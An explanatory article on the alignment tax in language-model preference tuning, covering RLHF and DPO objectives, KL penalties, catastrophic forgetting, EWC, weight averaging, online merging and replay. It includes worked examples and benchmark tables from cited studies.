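# Stability and Plasticity in Preference Tuning, and What the Alignment Tax Measures

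## Preference tuning, forgetting and the alignment tax

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and writes by drawing one token at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through several stages of training, including preference tuning, in which they train it on judgements of which responses are better to make it more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. This can also lower its scores on tests of reading, translation or reasoning that it previously did well on. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

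Neural networks that learn one task after another often get worse at the earlier ones. Research on continual learning studies why this happens and how to prevent it. Much recent work treats the alignment tax as another case of this forgetting. That interpretation is natural, but others are possible, and judging it requires knowing how preference tuning changes a model's probabilities.

### From pretraining to preference tuning

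In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues the text it receives. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes this by training the model to imitate good responses that developers have collected for a set of prompts, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

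Preference tuning works with comparisons instead, which are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. The classic recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who built OpenAI's InstructGPT models out of the base model GPT-3:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
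2. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of 33,000. The team trained a second network, the reward model, to give each response a number, higher for the ones that labellers preferred.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusted the weights so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

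The reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a person prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, which here is the model itself. PPO is on-policy because the model learns from responses it has just written, while SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy because people wrote the responses.

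Post-training recipes have grown since 2022. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that Lambert describes, used about a million examples for SFT, about a million pairs for preference tuning, and then about 10,000 prompts with automatically checkable answers for reinforcement learning. Several 2026 models add a final stage in which one model learns on-policy from a group of specialised teacher models. Because preference tuning is now one of several stages, a weakness in a finished model may come from another stage.

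### The objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning on the reward alone would push the model towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including strange responses that it scores wrongly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model from which the stage starts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in this standard form, with x for a prompt, y for a response, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model:

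maximise E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π writes. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π_ref. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward.

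This problem has an exact solution. Define

q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Some algebra shows that for any π the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). Only the second part depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best π is q itself. The ideal result of preference tuning is thus the reference model with each response reweighted by exp(r/β). A response that the reference model could never produce stays impossible, however high its reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had before.

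Suppose a prompt allows only two responses: A, a direct answer with reward 1, and B, an evasive one with reward 0. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. At β = 1, A gets the weight 0.2 × e ≈ 0.544 and B keeps 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 1.344, gives A a probability of 0.405. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.405, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.109 nats. Subtracting the divergence from the reward leaves a net value of about 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the unchanged reference model. Always answering with A would raise the reward to 1 but increase the divergence to log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats, for a net value of −0.61.

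| β | Probability of A (also the average reward) | KL from the reference model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.234 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.607 |

Lowering β increases reward, but each extra unit of reward takes more nats, rising from about 0.6 between β = 5 and β = 1 to about 3.2 between β = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it drops out of the reward gap, and the gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

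−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

In the example above, a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer A about 73% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. At β = 1, the optimal model's probabilities give exactly the same gap: log(0.405/0.2) − log(0.595/0.8) ≈ 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. The pairs come from a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues would ideally sample them from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets, which makes DPO clearly off-policy. Sampling new pairs from the model being trained brings DPO closer to on-policy, and the Tülu 3 recipe included such pairs.

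### Forgetting, and two meanings of plasticity

The exact solution reweights the responses to each prompt separately, so a model's responses to prompts that never appear in training could stay the same, and it need not forget how to translate. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its advice on job interviews can also shift the probabilities it assigns to French translations.

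Older work on neural networks gives much the same explanation. In *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013) describe catastrophic forgetting, in which a network exposed to new information completely loses what it had learned before. They attribute it to highly distributed internal representations that overlap. The term now covers partial losses too. For preference tuning, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define forgetting as C(π_ref) − C(π), where C is a model's average score over a set of general benchmarks. They compare forgetting with alignment gain, which is the increase in how often the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one on unseen pairs.

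These two quantities correspond to the two sides of the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learning system needs plasticity to learn new things and stability to retain old ones. Too much plasticity leads to catastrophic forgetting, while too much stability leads to what Mermillod and colleagues call entrenchment. In simulations of word learning, networks made fewer errors on the items they were trained on first, even when early and late items were presented the same total number of times, because the early items had already shaped the weights and left less room for adjustment. In preference tuning, an entrenched model would keep all its old scores but hardly change its behaviour.

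"Loss of plasticity" is a different problem from the stability-plasticity dilemma, which is a trade-off that even a healthy network faces at every update. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, use the term for networks that gradually stop being able to learn at all. They trained image-recognition networks on a long series of equally hard two-way choices, such as cats against houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th, well-tuned networks typically did about as well as a simple linear one, or worse. In another experiment, the team kept training on the old image classes as it added new ones, so that forgetting could not explain the result. The network still ended 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. This damage builds up over very long training, and a single round of preference tuning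 is much shorter.

Continual learning offers three main families of remedy against forgetting, which *From Weights to Features* (2026) lists in its review of the field:

- Regularization adds a penalty for changing the weights or outputs on which old abilities depend.
- Replay mixes material from earlier training, stored or regenerated, into the new training.
- Parameter isolation gives each new task its own weights and leaves the old ones alone.

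A survey by Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, adds a fourth family of methods, those that control the direction of each update. Under this classification, the KL penalty in preference tuning is already a form of regularization, applied to outputs. All of these methods can constrain a model too much. *From Weights to Features* uses "intransigence" to describe a model so constrained that it fails to learn the new task, and argues that low forgetting is therefore not enough to show success.

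### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early discussion of the tax in language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They described a concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and tested for this without preference tuning. They placed a 4,600-word prompt, made up of fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, before each test question and compared scores with and without it. They also tested models trained to behave as if the prompt were there.

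On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models much worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, so Askell and colleagues refer to "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, but formatting changes alone affected scores far more. They added that heavier interventions might well reduce performance.

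In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported that PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks, and they called this an alignment tax. The table gives results for their largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, with a few solved examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag tests commonsense completion, and the last row is a translation score.

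| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The PPO model lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation, but five of the translation points had already been lost after SFT, before preference tuning began. On DROP, removing the solved examples from the prompt shifts most of the loss from reinforcement learning to SFT, with the score falling from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and then to 13.1 after PPO. Some scores rose, mainly because of SFT. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 61.4%, the SFT model 70.0% and the PPO model 71.1%.

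Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the objective, γ · E(log π(x)), where x is now a passage of pretraining text. With each update for reward, the model also trains to predict ordinary text, a method known in continual learning as replay. PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses (see the last column), and labellers liked its responses about as much as before. Scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's, as did the score on SQuADv2 without solved examples (59.9 against 64.3). With the amount of pretraining data the team chose, training took twice as long.

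The team also tried the simpler fix of raising β, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. At β = 2, a hundred times the default, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP had still not fully recovered, and the reward had fallen sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining term covers text very different from those prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if alignment makes models worse at useful tasks. Some authors use the term more broadly to cover other deterrents. *Code Red!* (2025) separates a performance tax from the extra development work and the delay before release that alignment can cause. The stability-plasticity dilemma is relevant to the narrower sense, lost performance.

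Both papers are dated. GPT-3 is many generations old, and the three-step recipe is now used only as part of longer ones. The InstructGPT table shows that preference tuning can reduce a model's capability, but it cannot be used to estimate how much capability a current model loses in training.

### Two questions

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) equates the tax with the forgetting of pretrained abilities, but a lower score does not by itself show that a model has lost an ability. The paper measures the tax from the SFT model, whereas the main comparison for InstructGPT starts from GPT-3.

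In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of classification tasks and measured forgetting in several ways. Forgetting was often severe when judged by the models' own outputs, but a new classifier fitted to their internal features recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Retraining only the output layer closed about three quarters of the gap to a model trained on all tasks at once, and 96–99% of it for models that had used replay or a related method. Preference tuning differs greatly from classification, but it raises the same doubt about whether a lower benchmark score means that the model has lost an ability or that it no longer uses the ability in the way the test requires.

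The penalty that keeps a model close to its reference protects unwanted habits along with useful skills. In the two-response example at β = 1, the model still gives the evasive answer about 60% of the time. Alignment also has to survive later training, so *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as a continual process, with a term in the objective that anchors each new version to earlier aligned ones. If methods that keep more of the old model also change its behaviour less deeply, then a low alignment tax may come with alignment that later training easily undoes.

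## The view that the tax is forgetting: penalties on change and weight averaging

The most direct explanation of the alignment tax is that preference tuning makes a model forget. On this view, updates that increase reward disturb weights that other skills share, and nothing in the reward repairs the damage. If so, the tax should grow as training continues, and standard remedies for forgetting should shrink it. Lin and colleagues found both effects when they tuned small open models for reward and tried these remedies.

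### The loss during training

They worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the tax relative to the resulting SFT model, whose weights they call θ0. They then tuned it for reward on a dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main method was rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, they generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts with the current model, used a reward model to select the best response to each prompt, and trained the model on those. They also ran PPO and DPO.

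In their plots, as the reward rose from about 5 to about 6.75, French-to-English translation fell from about 30 to about 5 points on BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Reading comprehension on SQuAD and DROP fell from about 17 to about 11 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose and then fell, staying within a range of about one percentage point.

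The translation result looks like simple forgetting. The reading scores are harder to interpret because they were already low, and F1 also drops when a model puts a correct answer in a longer sentence. The common-sense curve fits the forgetting explanation worst, because forgetting alone would lower scores from the start. The early rounds must have helped with these questions, and a benchmark score shows only the net effect of gains and losses.

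Some support for this view comes from training without preferences. *Speciality vs Generality*, the first version of the same paper, fine-tuned Galactica, a language model for science, on multiple-choice medical questions, then tested it on other medical questions, common-sense questions and following general instructions. The model forgot more on tasks that differed greatly from the medical training. A model can evidently lose abilities in this way without any alignment training, as we would expect if the tax is forgetting.

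### Penalties on change

The oldest remedies subtract a penalty for change from the training objective. Write Δ for θ − θ0, the change in the weights, and Δ_i for the change in a single weight. With λ or β setting the strength, the common penalties are:

- L1 distance: λ times the sum of the absolute values of Δ_i. This tends to leave most weights exactly where they were and to concentrate the change in a few.
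- L2 distance: λ Σ Δ_i². This tolerates many small changes but makes large ones expensive.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC): (λ/2) Σ F_i Δ_i², where F_i estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i.
- Distillation: λ ‖π_θ(x) − π_θ0(x)‖², the squared difference between the outputs of the new and the old model on the same input.
- KL penalty: β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ0), the term already present in the standard objective for preference tuning.

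Lin and colleagues print their L1, L2 and distillation terms with a plus sign, but they are maximising reward, so the terms need a minus sign to discourage change.

EWC needs the most explanation. Its importance weights are the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix:

F_i = E[ (∂ log π_θ(y|x) / ∂θ_i)² ], evaluated at θ0,

where x comes from the old data and y is an output sampled from the old model. If a small change in weight i strongly affects the probabilities the model gives to its own outputs, F_i is large and the weight becomes expensive to move. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, also gives a Bayesian reading. After the old tasks, what the data imply about the weights is roughly a bell curve centred on θ0, narrow where F_i is large, and EWC uses that curve as the prior for the new task.

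Researchers compute F_i in several ways, and the choice can affect both accuracy and the λ that EWC needs. Van de Ven trained a network on five image-classification tasks in a row. Its final accuracy, averaged over the tasks, was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with F_i computed exactly and 83.4% with a shortcut that popular software libraries use. On an easier set of tasks every variant reached about 99%, but the shortcut needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A λ copied from a paper that computed F_i differently may therefore be badly wrong.

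For a language model, the exact calculation requires a separate gradient for every possible next token, so approximations are hard to avoid. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) estimates F_i from squared gradients over 100 batches of web text and tries values of λ from 1,000 to 40,000. EWC also needs text that resembles the pretraining data, and many developers of open models do not publish that data. Lin and colleagues did not include EWC in their comparison.

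### How weight penalties and output penalties are related

L2 and EWC act on weights, while distillation and the KL penalty act on outputs. For small changes, however, KL divergence is itself a weighted squared distance between weights. *Meta-Continual Learning of Neural Fields* (2025) derives this by expanding log π at the new weights, θ0 + Δ, in powers of Δ:

1. The divergence from the old model to the new one is the average, over the old model's outputs, of log π_θ0 − log π_(θ0+Δ). The constant terms cancel.
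2. The first-order term contains the average gradient of log π. This average is zero, because probabilities sum to one and any increase must come with an equal decrease elsewhere.
3. The second-order term contains the average matrix of second derivatives of log π, which equals −F, where F is the full Fisher matrix.

What remains is

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij Δ_i Δ_j.

Preference tuning uses the divergence in the other direction, from the new model to the old. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) expands this divergence and gets the same kind of quadratic expression.

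We can test the approximation on the two-response example from the previous section. Suppose the model has a single weight, the log-odds of the direct answer A, and A starts with a probability of 0.2. F for this weight is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the ideal solution moves the weight by 1/β.

| β | Change in log-odds | ½FΔ² | Exact KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0032 | 0.0035 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.109 |
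| 0.5 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 1.607 |

The formula is accurate for small changes, but it is too low by about a third at β = 0.5 and five times too high at β = 0.1, where the true divergence is close to its upper limit of log 5.

Setting the off-diagonal entries of F to zero in the formula gives EWC. Also setting the diagonal entries equal to each other gives the L2 penalty, which treats every weight as equally important to the outputs.

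Another difference is that EWC averages over the old data, while the KL penalty averages only over the new training prompts. This is probably why raising β did not fully restore InstructGPT's reading scores. If a weight matters for French but has no effect on replies to the new prompts, its F_i computed on those prompts is zero, so the KL penalty does not restrict changes to it.

### The price in reward

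To compare the remedies, Lin and colleagues collected the winning responses from the rejection-sampling run and trained the SFT model on them again, once for each combination of penalty and strength. L1, L2 and distillation all reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Early stopping and LoRA, which restricts the update to a small set of added weights, had the same two effects.

They tested the KL penalty separately, with PPO, at coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger coefficients preserved part of the reading score but lowered the reward. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward, so a weaker penalty did not improve alignment.

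We should expect a penalty to sacrifice some reward, because it steers training away from the models with the highest reward. This loss does not show that alignment and capability conflict at some deeper level. It is more useful to compare how much capability each remedy preserves for a given loss of reward, and by that standard the penalties did worse than a much simpler method.

### Weight averaging

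Weight averaging takes the finished model θ and the SFT model θ0 and mixes them weight by weight:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ.

Setting α to 0 gives the SFT model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned one. Developers can try any value in between without further training. Across values of α, averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores than nearly all the other methods tested. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on the other two groups of benchmarks.

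This result is surprising because the true optimum of an objective with an L2 penalty has the highest reward of any model at its distance from θ0, so an averaged model at the same distance cannot beat it on reward. If averaging still gives the better trade-off, either the penalised training stopped short of its optimum or two models at equal distance can forget different amounts. Both are plausible. The penalised models learned to imitate high-reward responses instead of maximising the reward directly, and the Fisher formula implies that equal steps in different weights can affect a model's outputs very unequally.

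Lin and colleagues offer another explanation, based on features, the patterns in an input that a model uses to reach its answer. In their simplified classifier each of two models relies on n features, of which they share n_o, and each feature misleads with probability p. A single model's accuracy increases with (1 − p)√n. If both models work on tasks with the same set of labels, the accuracy of their average increases in the same way with

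(1 − p) · √2 · n / √(n + n_o).

If two models each have n features and share n_o of them, the averaged model performs like a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. For n = 20, that is 40 features if the two models share none, about 27 if they share ten, and 20 if they share them all. More varied features help because they are less likely to fail together. Averaging brings no gain if the tasks have no labels in common.

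The argument explains the gains from averaging better than the losses. In the simplified classifier, averaging never makes the two models worse overall at their own tasks, but in the experiments it usually lowered the reward. The argument also treats alignment and reading comprehension as two classification problems, which is a loose analogy.

The layers nearest a network's input tend to capture basic properties of text that many tasks share, so averaging should help most there. To test this, the team divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the benchmark scores and the reward. The same was true for models tuned with DPO and PPO. This is at least one exception to the rule that retaining earlier abilities lowers reward.

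They built this into a method called heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each block its own ratio. The method keeps the mean ratio fixed and chooses the individual ratios that make about 2,000 high-reward responses from the tuned model most likely. This gave a better trade-off than a single ratio. Six or nine blocks did slightly worse than three, probably because the extra ratios fitted the reward data too closely.

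The team also applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, a model that its developers had made from Mistral-7B with DPO.

| | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging by block |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 | 8.10% | 9.32% |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 |
| Common sense (accuracy) | 66.34% | 66.55% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 |

Every score improved, though not by much.

For general use they recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they found to reduce the tax without hurting alignment. This probably means 20% old weights and 80% new ones, although their formula, taken literally, gives the reverse. The first version of the paper defines α as the share of the old model, and the plotted rewards for ratios between 0.1 and 0.6 stay close to the fully tuned model's reward. They acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the tax.

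### Merging during training

Averaging after training can only combine two finished models. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, moved the merging into the training itself. Let τ be the difference between the SFT model and the base model, and u the step that an ordinary optimizer would take next. Their method OnDARE updates the weights by

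θ ← θ + (1 − α) · S(u) + α · S(τ),

where S keeps a random selection of entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step adds a tiny part of the change that SFT had made earlier, with α between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. A variant, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead, and where u and τ disagree on the direction of a change it follows the larger. Training remained stable even when the team discarded 99.95% of the entries at every step.

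The team ran DPO on three models, using about 61,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives the average over 12 benchmarks, followed by the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten.

| Model | Before DPO | Plain DPO | KL penalty | Averaging after DPO | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 / 4.37 | 41.8 / 4.59 | 42.2 / 4.59 | 42.0 / 4.56 | 42.3 / 4.83 |
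| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 / 6.97 | 58.4 / 7.18 | 58.5 / 6.95 | 58.2 / 6.90 | 59.5 / 7.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 / 7.97 | 58.0 / 8.04 | 59.0 / 8.12 | 56.8 / 8.15 | 59.3 / 8.23 |

OnDARE was best on both measures for all three models. Simple averaging, which did best in the earlier comparison, gave mixed results and lowered the benchmark average of Llama-3-8B by 1.2 points. For that model, most of the penalties improved both scores, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between reward and retention.

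The table also weakens the case that the tax is forgetting, because plain DPO did not lower the benchmark average of any of the three models. Scores fell only in particular areas, such as agent tasks, where the smallest model dropped from 70.8 to 67.5. If a remedy for forgetting raises a model above its starting point, it must be doing something besides preventing forgetting.

The trade-off reappeared when the team varied the strength of merging. With the weakest merging, the 1.8B model reached 4.85 on MT-Bench, but its benchmark average fell to 39.2. With the strongest merging, training broke down and the average was 7.4. Merging less often reduced the MT-Bench score more than the benchmark average, so Lu and colleagues concluded that merging at every step matters more for gaining reward than for preventing forgetting.

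They also lowered the KL coefficient β on the 7B model to 0.001, which left DPO almost unconstrained. DPO's MT-Bench score dropped to 6.25, below the SFT model's, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9. Beyond a certain point, changing the model further damages alignment as well as capability.

### Averaging on newer models

More recent tests cover more of the training process. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged the weights of the base and released instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, so the comparison covers SFT and all later training. They also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the tuned Gemma-3 models' average confidence was over 90%, compared with about 40% for the base models, with no matching gain in accuracy.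 Averaging recovered much of the lost calibration.

The results for Gemma-3-12B show both the method's appeal and a serious problem. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. ToxiGen is a toxicity benchmark on which higher scores mean safer behaviour. The calibration error is measured on MMLU-Pro.

| Share of tuned weights | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen |
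|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.40 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

An equal mix of base and tuned weights scores higher than either model on MMLU-Pro but loses much of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions. A mix with 90% tuned weights gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and loses less than one point on IFEval, but it also loses 28 of the tuned model's 43-point advantage over the base model on ToxiGen. Qwen2.5-7B's ToxiGen score drops just as suddenly, from 82.8 to 58.1 with only 10% base weights, slightly below its base model's 60.3.

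Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. The Qwen figures do not quite support this, and a developer would compare the merged model with the tuned one it replaces. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge changed little across the mixes. A toxicity benchmark measures only one aspect of safety, but the drop is large enough to show that averaging does not weaken all trained behaviour in proportion.

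The choice of merging method may matter too. Hu and colleagues found similar curves with three methods, but *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) reports that methods designed to reduce interference between the merged models did the most damage, both to the abilities that training had targeted and to others that appeared during training. All the models in Lin, Lu and Hu's experiments have at most 27 billion parameters and are far behind the current frontier, though Hu and colleagues found that the gains from averaging grew with model size, to more than four points on MMLU-Pro for the 12B and 27B models.

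### What the trade-off curve leaves out

These experiments judge a remedy by plotting one measure of alignment against one measure of capability. The alignment measure is usually a reward model's score or a preference rating, averaged over many prompts. It gives little information about depth, meaning whether the new behaviour extends beyond the first words of a reply and beyond the kinds of prompts used in training. If one model changes only how its replies open and another changes its behaviour throughout, they can still get the same average reward, and the plot would show them as equally aligned. The ToxiGen results show how much a plot of two measures can leave out.

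The curve also does not show how durable the alignment is. An averaged model keeps only a fraction α of the tuned model's distance from θ0, so later training may not have to move the weights as far to undo the alignment. But the remaining change may be just as hard to remove. Finding out would require training the averaged models further and measuring their behaviour again, which none of these experiments did.

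## Replay and parameter isolation as remedies for forgetting

Weight averaging and most penalties on change give up some new behaviour to preserve old abilities. Replay, parameter isolation and gradient projection work differently, but each can also stop the model from learning some of the new behaviour.

### Replaying pretraining text

Replay, like InstructGPT's pretraining mix, adds a loss on old material to the loss on the new data, so an update that damages an old skill also raises the total loss.

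Replay is harder to use with a pretrained language model than with a network that has learned ten separate tasks, which can replay a few hundred stored examples of each. The language model's abilities come from a trillion or more tokens of text rather than a list of tasks. Many developers keep that text private, and a small sample of it will leave out much of what the model learned.

Lin and colleagues could test replay because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public. They added random pretraining text in amounts from a quarter of the alignment data to four times as much, or up to 80% of each batch. Replay beat weight averaging only on reading comprehension. They attributed its weaker results on common-sense questions and translation to the sample's limited coverage of the pretraining data. They give that coverage as about 0.01% in the main text and 0.03% in an appendix. The appendix figure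 matches the token counts reported there, 400 million out of 1.2 trillion. A random sample that small may contain very little French, which the translation test requires.

A larger set of experiments seems to contradict this. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on twelve kinds of text, and found that 1% of pretraining data in the mix was enough to prevent most forgetting. In their fitted formula, the rise in pretraining loss is

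A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where D is the number of new tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of old text. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. Replay enters the formula in the same way as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so with p at 1% the model forgets as if it were 6.4 times larger, and the first term shrinks by a factor of four. For mathematics exercises, which differ more from web text, it shrinks by a factor of about 28.

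The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of web text, so a skill that few documents use hardly affects it. A model could keep a low average loss while its translation gets much worse. Bethune and colleagues also trained their models to imitate text rather than to earn reward, and did not compare replay with averaging.

In their experiments, models trained with 1% of old text reached nearly the same loss on the new text as without replay, but needed more steps. Replay can even help with the new task. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Kotha and Liang showed in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) that replay made new data up to 2.06 times as effective when they introduced that data late in pretraining. With too much replay, however, the model sees too little of the new material.

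### Replay that the model writes itself

A language model can generate text that resembles its training data, so developers may not need the original data for replay. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a document. It produced text such as the start of a medical paper, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for designing chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty, computed on the self-generated text, prevented almost all of that decline.

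Unlike the usual KL penalty in preference tuning, theirs is computed on text sampled from the old model, including text that the new training prompts don't cover. They also measured the divergence from the old model to the new one, the reverse of the usual direction.

The form of the replay loss mattered too. When the replay text came from another model's pretraining data, training on it with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, while the KL penalty worked well on the same text. This is probably because learning to imitate unfamiliar text changes the model's predictions, whereas the KL penalty only keeps them from changing. On text that the old model wrote, the two losses have the same average gradient, but the next-token loss is noisier.

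General samples still leave open which abilities the replay protects. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, published in October 2026, had the model generate replay for named tasks:

1. They wrote a "Task Bank", a list of old tasks with short descriptions and optional examples. It covered general knowledge (MMLU), everyday situations (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ).
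2. A frozen copy of the model, taken before the new training, wrote questions and answers for those tasks.
3. They mixed these examples into the new task's data and fine-tuned the model on both.
4. They tested the model on four tasks that had played no part in the replay: ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, PIQA and SVAMP.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, after it learned C-STANCE, a three-way classification task. Changes are in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

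| Training | Gain on C-STANCE | Average change on the four outside tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | +27.8 | −4.34 |
| Replay of one old task | +27.7 | −3.99 |
| Replay of stored examples from all four bank tasks | +27.9 | +0.86 |
| Replay written by the frozen copy for all four | +27.9 | +1.07 |

Replaying self-written examples worked as well as replaying stored ones, and it also protected tasks outside the bank. Most of the average gain came from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the score rose by about three points. Scores on the other three tasks stayed within a point of their original values, which is better evidence that the model kept its abilities than that it improved.

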